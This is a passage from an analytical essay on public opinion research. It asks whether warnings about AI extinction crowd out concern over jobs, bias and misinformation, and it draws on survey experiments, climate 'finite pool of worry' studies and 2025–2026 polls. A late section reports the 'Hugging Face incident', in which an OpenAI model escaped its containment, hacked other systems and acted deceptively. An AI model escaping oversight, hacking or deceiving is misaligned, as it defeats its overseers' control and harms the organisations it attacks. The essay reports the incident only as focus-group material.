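| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI will replace human experts and put them out of a job | +9 percentage points | −3 to +4 percentage points |

In the third row, fear of losing control fell even among people who had just read about catastrophe, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included fairly mild claims, such as that people may rely too much on AI, while the second included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people agree with the stronger claims, so the averages fell in every group. They fell least in the Doomsday group, which finished about 0.2 points above the readers of articles on language models and almost 0.6 above the readers of articles on recommendation systems. The warning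 therefore does seem to have increased fear of losing control.

Only the last row bears on distraction. The share of people who expected AI to put human experts out of work rose by about 8 percentage points more than it did among the neutral readers. If fear of catastrophe crowded out concern about jobs, the difference should have been in the opposite direction. The p-values that Hou and colleagues report imply an interval of roughly −1 to +17 points, so a rise is likely but not certain, and a substantial fall is unlikely. The result is also weaker evidence because it was one of 13 outcomes.

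Hou and colleagues emphasise a combined measure of whether AI will replace people, which didn't change. By their analysis, the data were seven times as likely if the packet had no effect as if it had one. But the measure mixes what people expect with what they want. It includes whether people would want an AI system to manage their medical treatment, and a frightening article could easily make them want that less while making them expect more job losses, so that the two changes would cancel out.

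Critics also worry that stories about AI with a will of its own lead people to blame companies less for ordinary harms. Participants in the study ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for incidents such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information. Reading the Doomsday packet, seven pages about dangerous AI, didn't noticeably shift blame away from companies. The average rank of developers moved from 1.96 to 2.01, where 1 means most responsible, and it moved by about as much after the neutral packets.

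This is encouraging for people who issue extinction warnings, but it isn't a replication. Hou and colleagues measured what people expect to happen to jobs, not how much they care, and didn't ask how worrying people found bias or misinformation. The Doomsday packet also isn't purely about extinction, since it mentions Hinton's fear of an internet full of false information.

### What a forced choice can show

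Critics may object that ratings don't show which danger people would act on, because people can rate every danger highly and still have to choose among them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between messages about AI. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

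Of the six themes, jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

All four researchers work in advocacy or related fields, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they have no obvious motive to play down the risk of extinction, though they do have a stake in finding messages that work. They hope that anger about jobs and children will produce rules, such as independent audits and testing before release, that also guard against catastrophe. A similar sequence, from current problems to future ones, did well in the focus groups described in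 Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can matter a lot. A single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might also have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction messages' poor results partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

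It would be tempting to cite the ranking as proof that extinction and immediate harms compete. But they have to compete in a ranking, whatever people feel. In the simplest way of scoring such choices, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as best and loses a point each time someone picks it as worst. Every question therefore hands out one point and takes one away, and the scores always add up to zero:

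$$\sum_{\text{messages}} (\text{times best} - \text{times worst}) = 0$$

Suppose a woman rates her concern about four dangers from 1 to 10 and picks the best and worst of four messages about them. She then watches a frightening film about AI and becomes more worried about all four dangers.

| Danger | Concern before | Concern after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | 8 | 9 | +1 | 0 |
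| Harm to children | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased decisions | 6 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| Extinction | 5 | 10 | −1 | +1 |

Her ratings show that she is more concerned about lost jobs and biased decisions than before, but in the forced choice both now score lower relative to extinction. If she stopped caring about AI and all four ratings fell by four points, her forced-choice scores wouldn't change, because a ranking shows which message people prefer but not how much they care about any of them.

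Trippenbach and colleagues also measured preferences only once and didn't warn some participants about extinction beforehand, so they couldn't estimate how one concern affects another. Their results are useful for a campaigner who has money for only one advertisement. Existential risk was the least motivating theme on average, which is weak evidence against the idea that extinction is so gripping that people ignore everything else. The evidence is weak because a story can hold people's attention without making them sign a petition.

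Researchers could test the distraction hypothesis with a forced choice if they assigned participants at random and left extinction off the list. One group would read about extinction and another would read neutral articles. Both would then rank biased hiring software, AI-made false news and lost jobs against problems unrelated to AI, such as hospital waiting times. If the first group ranked AI's immediate harms lower, it couldn't be because they had placed extinction above them, since extinction wouldn't be on the list. The rankings that Hoes and Gilardi collected might serve the same purpose, depending on what was on the lists.

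## Whether worry is limited: evidence from the pandemic, war and climate change

If warnings of extinction crowd out concern about biased software, they must use up some limited mental resource. Psychologists have long debated whether worry is such a resource, mostly by studying how other crises affect concern about climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic gave almost everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks, which made it a large but messy test of the idea.

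### What should happen when a new threat appears

The idea of a finite pool of worry, in which more fear of one threat leaves less for others, goes back to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. In 1991 they studied the narrower question of whether people would rather have two bad events happen on the same day or on different days. People generally preferred different days, which Linville and Fischer explained by proposing that coping with bad events uses up a limited emotional reserve that refills with time.

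In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) applied the idea to public risks. She warned that campaigns to frighten people about global warming might reduce their concern about other dangers. The distraction hypothesis is the same claim about warnings of AI extinction.

Her main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers, who rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. In one of two scenarios, they received a forecast of unfavourable weather for the coming season. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. But the experiment had only 14 participants,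 as Ekinci and Van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises*. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to +0.04.

According to the rival hypothesis, affect generalization, fear of one threat spreads to others. The idea comes from experiments that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983. Students read a short, newspaper-style account of one person's death from a cause such as leukaemia, fire or murder, then estimated how many people die each year from various causes. Reading about a death raised estimates for unrelated causes about as much as for similar ones, although Johnson and Tversky had expected larger increases for similar causes. A sad story in which nobody died also raised the estimates, and a happy story lowered them. The stories therefore seemed to work by changing the students' mood, which affected how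 they judged every danger.

If worry is a finite pool, people should worry less about climate change when a dangerous virus appears, but if affect generalizes, meaning that worry about one threat spreads to others, they should worry more. Researchers have since added the hypothesis of a finite pool of attention, which predicts that people will read, talk and think less about climate change while the virus dominates their lives. It doesn't predict how worried they will be when asked.

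### Climate concern during the pandemic

In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019, a year before the first lockdown. In June 2020, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again. Because the study followed the same people, a change in who answered could affect the average only through dropout.

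Concern about climate change hardly moved. Of four questions about how serious it is, answers changed significantly on only one. People's ratings of how serious it was for themselves and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Agreement that climate change is real and caused by humans rose very slightly. After three months of fairly strict lockdown, 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

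The researchers also counted tweets containing the word "climate". These made up 0.145% of tweets posted from the UK from March 2019 to February 2020, but only 0.064% from March to August 2020, and the highest monthly share in the later period was below the lowest in the earlier one. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total. If they had displaced other subjects evenly, the climate share would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Many pandemic tweets must have used other words, such as "lockdown", but the pandemic probably still reduced attention to climate change by far more than even displacement would have.

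The survey answers may also have stayed stable because school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and Australian wildfires between the two surveys raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard of these events didn't change their views more than people who hadn't. The questions also covered beliefs about climate change more than feelings of worry, and Hoes and Gilardi's questions about AI have the same limitation.

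In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately. An earlier presentation of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes the data: about 15,000 survey responses from six cities in the United States, Italy and China between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative US sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

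The supplementary tables to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* give the results for the six cities. Each figure below is the estimated change in people's answers when the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases rose by one unit. If the researchers used natural logarithms, this means cases multiplied by about 2.7.

| Threat | Worry about it | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
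| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Terrorism | +0.001 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.01 (not significant) |

As cases rose, people thought less about climate change and terrorism but didn't worry less about either. These changes are small. The estimates imply that when daily cases rise from 10 to 10,000, thinking about climate change falls by roughly 0.07 points, worry about it rises by the same amount, and worry about the economy rises by about 0.4. People in the same city share a case count, so the 15,000 responses contain less information about the effect of cases than 15,000 independent responses would.

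In the representative US sample, people who worried more about COVID-19 also worried much more about climate change. Some people worry about everything, which weakens this as evidence for affect generalization. Following the same people over time allows a better comparison. Sisco and colleagues did this and found that climate worry tended to be higher when a person's worry about COVID-19 had increased. Their 2023 article concludes that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

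Weber wrote that article with six co-authors, and Lorraine Whitmarsh co-wrote the UK study. Whitmarsh's earlier work had linked the 2008 recession to doubts about climate change. Both researchers therefore helped publish evidence against a hypothesis that their own research had supported.

### The case from social media

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, still think the pandemic drew on a finite pool of worry. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) describes their analysis of nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. As cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, even though Twitter had more daily users. A finite pool of attention would also explain this drop. But the remaining climate tweets also contained less fear and anger, which Smirnov and Hsieh took as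 a sign that people were less worried.

A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. The researchers used three tools for detecting emotion from word choice and controlled for hurricanes, wildfires, news coverage and the 2020 election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again declined when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years, which would make sense if people got used to the pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that surveys seem to favour the finite pool of attention.

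Climate tweets can become calmer on average without their writers becoming less worried. For example, ordinary users might post 100 frightened climate tweets a day, while scientists and news organisations post 100 neutral ones. When a pandemic begins, the frightened tweets fall by 60 because their writers are now tweeting about hospitals, while the neutral ones fall by only 20. The frightened share drops from 50% to 33%, though every user may be as worried about the climate as before. To find out whether worry had fallen, researchers would have to follow individual users or ask them.

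Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined all the links that people in the United States shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, so people could still turn their attention back to climate change when such events occurred.

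### An experiment in Amsterdam

Researchers could not randomly assign people to live through a pandemic, so in May 2021 Ekinci and Van Lange, then both at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, randomly assigned people to read about one. They preregistered two experiments to test the two hypotheses against each other, and recruited 402 and 400 UK participants from Prolific, which Hoes and Gilardi also used.

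Half the participants read a gloomy article about COVID-19, with photographs, and then wrote down what worried them most about the pandemic. The other half read about the history of doors and wrote down what they would look for when buying one. The gloomy article raised anxiety as intended. In the first experiment, its readers rated their anxiety at 47 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who read about doors.

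Participants in the first experiment then said how much of a possible £10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity. The COVID-19 group offered 5p more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 56p less to 65p more. Their intentions to act on climate change were 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. At the usual one-sided 5% level, the results rule out a fall of more than about 46p in donations or 0.06 points in intentions. In the second experiment, which asked about helping refugees, the article again made no detectable difference.

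Frightening people about one crisis therefore made them neither less nor more willing to act on another. More anxious participants did give more to the charity, which offers some support for affect generalization, but this is only a correlation. Ekinci and Van Lange measured willingness to act and general anxiety, not worry about climate change in particular, so someone could have worried less about climate change and still given the same £3.

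By then the control group had also lived with COVID-19 for more than a year. If the pandemic had already reduced people's worry about the climate, an experiment that added one more article about COVID-19 would have detected little of that reduction. The Zurich experiments on AI have the same problem.

### War, dirty air and other mixed results

War is a harsher test. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine from September and October 2023. Respondents rated how far the war had changed their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and just over half answered 10. They also said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

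About 56% of those people were highly concerned about the climate, compared with 44% of people who rated the war's impact at 5 or below. After adjusting for age, gender and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek report an odds ratio of 2.35 and describe the first group as 2.35 times more likely to be highly concerned. That overstates the gap, because 2.35 is the ratio of the groups' odds of high rather than low concern, not the ratio of their probabilities of high concern. People who rated the impact between 6 and 9 didn't differ significantly from those who rated it 5 or below.

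This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the finite pool, which predicts that the people most worried about the war should worry least about climate change. But the survey compares different people at one moment. Its results would look the same if climate worry had fallen everywhere after the invasion, but least among those hit hardest. Respondents inclined to choose the top of one scale may also choose the top of the next. Błaszczyk and Dyczek acknowledge that they have no data from before the war, and that respondents may not have separated climate change from the environmental damage caused by the war.

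Other results support some crowding out. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, but a rise across several other European countries. They also describe a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies compared with messages about climate alone. Of the climate studies, this is probably the closest in method to the AI headline studies. But a German experiment on the war in Ukraine found no fall in willingness to support climate action.

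The strongest recent evidence for displacement comes from Nanjing. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of residents from 2018–2019 and 2022. In the second survey, residents saw air pollution as less risky, and more of them found any given level of pollution acceptable. The air had become cleaner and trust in the government's ability to control pollution had grown, but Liu and colleagues found that neither change explained the fall in perceived risk. However, their test relied on differences in exposure between residents, so it could have missed the effect of clearer skies that the whole city noticed. Many other things could also have changed in the three or four years between the surveys.

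### Why attention can fall while worry stays the same

Much of the disagreement disappears when we group the studies by what they measured. Those that used tweets, shared links or questions about what people had been thinking about mostly found that people paid less attention to climate change, while those that asked how serious or worrying it is mostly found little change.

The surveys and the tweets probably differ partly because asking people how worried they are about climate change draws their attention to it. The surveys therefore measure how much people worry when reminded, while the tweets measure how often they bring the subject up themselves. A pandemic can make people bring up climate change much less often without changing how worried they say they are when asked.

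Whether this counts as a finite pool of worry depends partly on how worry is defined. If it means time spent feeling afraid, a person who hasn't thought about the climate since February has worried about it less, but survey questions about general concern won't measure that change. The Twitter researchers may therefore be right that people spent less time feeling afraid of climate change, even if they are wrong that people found it less frightening.

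The distinction doesn't explain all the results. Residents of Nanjing changed their judgment of a risk, and the Europeans in Genschel's experiment changed their support for policies. The best reading of the evidence is that attention is often limited, while worry is limited only sometimes, and usually only slightly.

### How far this applies to AI

Most of these studies pair a real crisis with an unrelated, more distant one. AI's extinction risk and its immediate harms, by contrast, come from the same technology. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have applied the two hypotheses mainly to largely unrelated threats.

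For connected threats, the six-city results may be a better guide. As COVID-19 spread, people thought and talked more about jobs and the economy, and news coverage of both increased. Similarly, a story about AI and extinction could remind readers of biased software rather than distract them from it. The analogy is loose, however, because the pandemic was destroying jobs, whereas a warning about superintelligence doesn't make a hiring tool more biased. People may also treat two connected risks as alternatives. Liu and colleagues give the example of climate change and nuclear power, where reducing one risk can mean accepting more of the other. Readers who think governments must choose between regulating today's AI and preparing for tomorrow's may see the two dangers this way.

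Hoes and Gilardi's capability ratings give a hint that extinction headlines make immediate harms seem more likely. If they do, there are two possible reasons. One is Johnson and Tversky's mood effect, which should raise estimates of every danger, including house fires. The other is that readers reason that a technology dangerous in one way is probably dangerous in others, which should make only AI's harms seem more likely. An experiment could separate the two by asking about a few dangers unrelated to AI.

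The near and distant threats also have opposite roles in the AI debate. In the climate research, the threat that might use up people's worry was already killing people. Critics of extinction warnings fear that a speculative future danger will displace concern about harms people can already see. Weber's account makes this unlikely, because she argues that personal experience alarms people far more than abstract, delayed and statistical risks do. By her reasoning, someone who has lost money to a cloned voice should have less worry left for superintelligence. The finite pool of worry hypothesis would then support the opposite complaint, that AI's present harms distract people from extinction. But few people have knowingly suffered from a biased algorithm, so many immediate harms may be almost as abstract to the public as extinction is.

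The critics can find more support in Evensen and colleagues' suggestion that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020. Older studies found that the 2008 recession did reduce climate concern, perhaps because fewer people had settled views then. Concern about AI's immediate harms was much newer in spring 2023, when many people had only just heard of ChatGPT, so it may have been easier to displace.

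A few headlines are a much weaker cause of worry than a pandemic. If months of lockdown barely reduced British concern about climate change, it would be surprising if five short news items had used up people's capacity to worry about misinformation. The climate research therefore makes Hoes and Gilardi's main result more believable. It also makes the result less informative about distraction in general, because their experiments measured beliefs and not attention.

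Testing for a loss of attention would not be difficult. Ekinci and Van Lange asked participants to choose two topics to read about from COVID-19, climate change, refugees, fashion, sports and online programmes. Those who had already read about COVID-19 had 1.5 times the odds of picking it again. An AI version could show people headlines about extinction or about doors, then let them choose from a list of articles that included facial recognition, deepfakes and football. If the extinction group chose fewer articles about AI's immediate harms, the headlines would have distracted them from those harms.

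## How people judge a technology that might end humanity

Participants in the Zurich experiments rated extinction by AI as less likely than AI's immediate harms but about as significant, and reading headlines about extinction hardly changed their view of those harms. How far this result applies to other warnings depends on the reason for it. If readers' views stayed the same because they didn't believe the headlines, a more believable warning might have a different effect. But if people judge each risk on its own, even a terrifying warning should not change their opinion of biased software.

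### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction in several ways since the last Zurich experiment in June 2024. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes, and ran another survey in March 2026. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June. Politico and Quinnipiac University released polls in September, after new warnings from people in the industry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers the Politico poll, and Quinnipiac published its results as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

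| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% say somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | How concerned are you that "a technology" will end the human race? | 41% are somewhat or very concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | About a quarter say likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | About two thirds see at least a moderate risk |
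| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% are somewhat or very concerned |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone might consider a 5 percent chance of extinction a moderate risk but not likely, and so could be in Politico's two thirds but not The Argument's quarter. The title of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the Politico result, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

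People's answers also depend on the time period they are asked about. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction, without setting a time limit, and 44% said somewhat or very likely. That month the research group Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The ten-year limit in Hoes and Gilardi's question probably lowered respondents' likelihood ratings too.

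"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that it could mean people think the outcome is likely, think it would be terrible, or feel anxious about it. When the group asked people in 2023 how much they worried in daily life about negative effects of any kind from AI, 72% said only a little or not at all. Even in 2026, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two political issues.

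In polls that ask about both immediate harms and extinction, people are still mostly more concerned about immediate harms. In YouGov's March survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, twice as many as feared that a technology would end the human race. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. But harmful uses of AI include engineered pandemics as well as deepfakes, so that result doesn't clearly show greater concern about immediate harms.

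The most detailed comparison comes from the research group Clearer Thinking, which asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 AI risks from 0 to 4. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Bias ranked tenth and superintelligence thirteenth. The top three scored clearly higher than nearly all the others, and the possible suffering of AI systems scored clearly lowest. The risks in between, including bias and superintelligence, scored close together, so the study can't establish that people worry more about bias than about superintelligence. Handing over more and more control to AI ranked seventh, scoring slightly higher than bias.

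The 2024 ordering therefore still holds for misinformation, scams and privacy, and probably for jobs. It is uncertain for bias, the harm that critics of extinction warnings mention most often. None of these polls repeated the separate questions about capability, likelihood and impact, so we don't know whether people still rate extinction and immediate harms as equally significant.

### One estimate can change without the others

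The best-supported idea is that people judge AI's risks separately, although the separation is incomplete. Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis put existential and immediate risks in different groups. But extinction headlines also made people see AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, and this increase was half to two thirds as large as the increase for existential harms. If people judged the two completely separately, the headlines should not have changed how they saw immediate harms.

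Different people also worry about different risks. In Clearer Thinking's study, conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about inequality and bias, but the two groups showed no clear difference on the other 14 risks, including superintelligence. More spiritual people were more concerned about superintelligence, autonomous weapons and relationships with AI, but not noticeably more about bias. These correlations are weak, and they don't rule out a general tendency to worry about AI.

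Voters connect some distant dangers of AI with more familiar ones. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 registered US voters and about 120 AI researchers to rate 18 risks for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Voters who thought AI was likely to cause a catastrophe such as the collapse of civilisation also tended to think it likely to cause a financial meltdown. The AI researchers mostly didn't make that connection.

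The 2026 polls allow a crude check over time. In September, after the new warnings, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That share might have fallen if the warnings had distracted people from everyday harms. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from a single question and other news about AI could have offset a fall.

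People can change one belief about extinction without changing another. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. All participants then answered the same question about a risk that would kill all humans.

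Thinking about the city first made the stakes of extinction more obvious. The median probability of extinction that people required before making its prevention the top priority was 9.5% with the city question and 20% without it. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they weighed preventing extinction against current issues such as health care and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it.

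In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a disaster's probability by its consequences. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Both groups in that second experiment averaged about −0.7 on the priority scale, favouring current issues. Both groups in the first had leaned slightly towards preventing extinction when asked nearly the same question. People's priorities evidently can shift, but they didn't shift with the beliefs that the researchers changed.

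This is mildly reassuring about the distraction hypothesis, because people may become more convinced of the danger without changing how they rank their other concerns. But Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, and none of the competing issues was a harm caused by AI.

### Why extinction rates no higher than lost jobs

One possible reason for the similar impact ratings is insensitivity to scale, meaning that beyond a certain size, bigger disasters stop seeming much worse.

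Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to study how people judge the largest disasters. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad.

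That could look like insensitivity to scale, but someone who carefully counted the dead would give the same answer. If *N* people are alive, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying costs 0.8*N* lives, and the step from there to extinction costs only another 0.2*N*. Extinction becomes uniquely bad only if we also count *F*, the future people who would never live:

$$0.2N + F > 0.8N \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F > 0.6N$$

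With eight billion people alive, *F* would have to exceed 4.8 billion. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that humanity could have at least 10 million billion future lives, so anyone who gives those lives even a little weight should find extinction uniquely bad.

To find out why most people didn't, Schubert and colleagues gave other randomly assigned groups different versions of the scenario.

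| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In both countries, a short reminder of the long-term consequences doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The versions with zebras and sterility suggest that without such a reminder, people focus on the victims, although the American result for sterility narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who already considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad even without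 the reminder.

Neglect of the future can explain why extinction doesn't stand out from a catastrophe that kills billions, but not why it doesn't stand out from job losses, which kill far fewer people.

The ten-point scale is a more likely reason. Someone who rates lost jobs at 8 can rate extinction no higher than 10, even if she thinks it a million times worse. This limit alone should still leave extinction with a slightly higher average, but a minority of very low ratings could erase the difference. Suppose 70% of participants rate the impact of extinction at 10, while the other 30% find the question absurd and answer 3. The average is 7.9, and lost jobs could reach the same average if nearly everyone answered 8.

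Some people may also give extinction a low rating because they wouldn't mind it. In a March 2024 survey of Americans by Coleman and colleagues, 66% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 27% said neither good nor bad, and 7% said good. People who don't consider extinction bad ought to still call it significant, but respondents don't always separate how large an effect is from how bad it is. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated AI's benefits about as highly on impact as both kinds of risk, so many may have rated everything on the list as having a large impact.

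The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is the best evidence that people can tell these outcomes apart. Respondents also rated likelihood and impact separately, but the impact scale was a 100-point slider labelled from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". Both voters and AI researchers rated existential risks as much less likely than other risks and substantially more impactful. The category included dystopia and the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so the comparison with the Zurich ratings isn't exact. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people are generally unable to see extinction as worse than everyday harms.

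The idea that the scale produced the equal ratings in Zurich is still a conjecture. Hoes and Gilardi's archived data would show whether a minority of very low answers pulled down the average for extinction. A new survey could also remove the upper limit, for example by asking how many lost jobs would be as bad as the death of one person.

Extinction warnings could distract from lost jobs by making them look trivial in comparison, but only if people see extinction as far worse. If they do, and the scale doesn't capture the difference, the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 is easier to understand.

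### Disbelief and the Hugging Face incident

Extinction warnings may also have little effect because people don't find them plausible. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. About 71% of the Americans gave an estimate below their own threshold.

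But 5% is also the median machine-learning researcher's estimate for AI, and it is hardly disbelief. The experiment with the city of one million also casts doubt on people's stated reason, because lowering the probability they required didn't raise the priority they gave to extinction.

The focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026 suggest that the kind of evidence matters. In these dial tests, separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

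For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

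Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. The August groups were separate sessions held weeks later, and their script also included an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Focus groups are also small, and participants can influence one another.

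Some other evidence fits this explanation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a good reason to discount their warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%, despite three years of warnings.

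That last figure is puzzling, because if the Hugging Face incident is so persuasive, we might expect it to have increased conservatives' concern by September. Perhaps few of them had heard about it, as in the focus groups, or perhaps its effect fades once people leave the room. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read about the incident, an executive's warning or neither, and questioning them again a month later.

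Of the possible explanations for the Zurich result, disbelief gives the most reason to doubt that it applies to later warnings. In early 2024, extinction headlines described something that many readers could dismiss as speculation. A warning based on a real incident may change beliefs more, and could therefore displace more concern about immediate harms. It could also increase that concern, because an AI system that hacks other organisations is itself doing immediate harm. The Engagious research doesn't show which happens, because its script began with jobs, children and privacy, and its summary doesn't compare concern about those problems before and after the incident came up.

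### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the failure of extinction warnings on people's reluctance to think about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they minimise or reject the message and hold more tightly to their existing beliefs. The supporting research is on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care.

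The Zurich experiments count against a strong version of the claim. Readers' belief in the danger rose, when it should have stayed the same or fallen if they had rejected the message. But the increase was modest, and participants answered immediately after reading. Trippenbach and colleagues expect a bold message to catch people's attention at first and lose them later, which such a survey would miss.

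Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence points to an explanation other than avoidance of death. They note that online searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after reports of suicides linked to AI chatbots. A teenager's suicide is at least as vivid a reminder of death as a warning about superintelligence, yet it attracted interest. They explain this by saying that parents can easily imagine losing a child, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. That is plausible and agrees with what Engagious found, but it largely removes the need to invoke avoidance of death.

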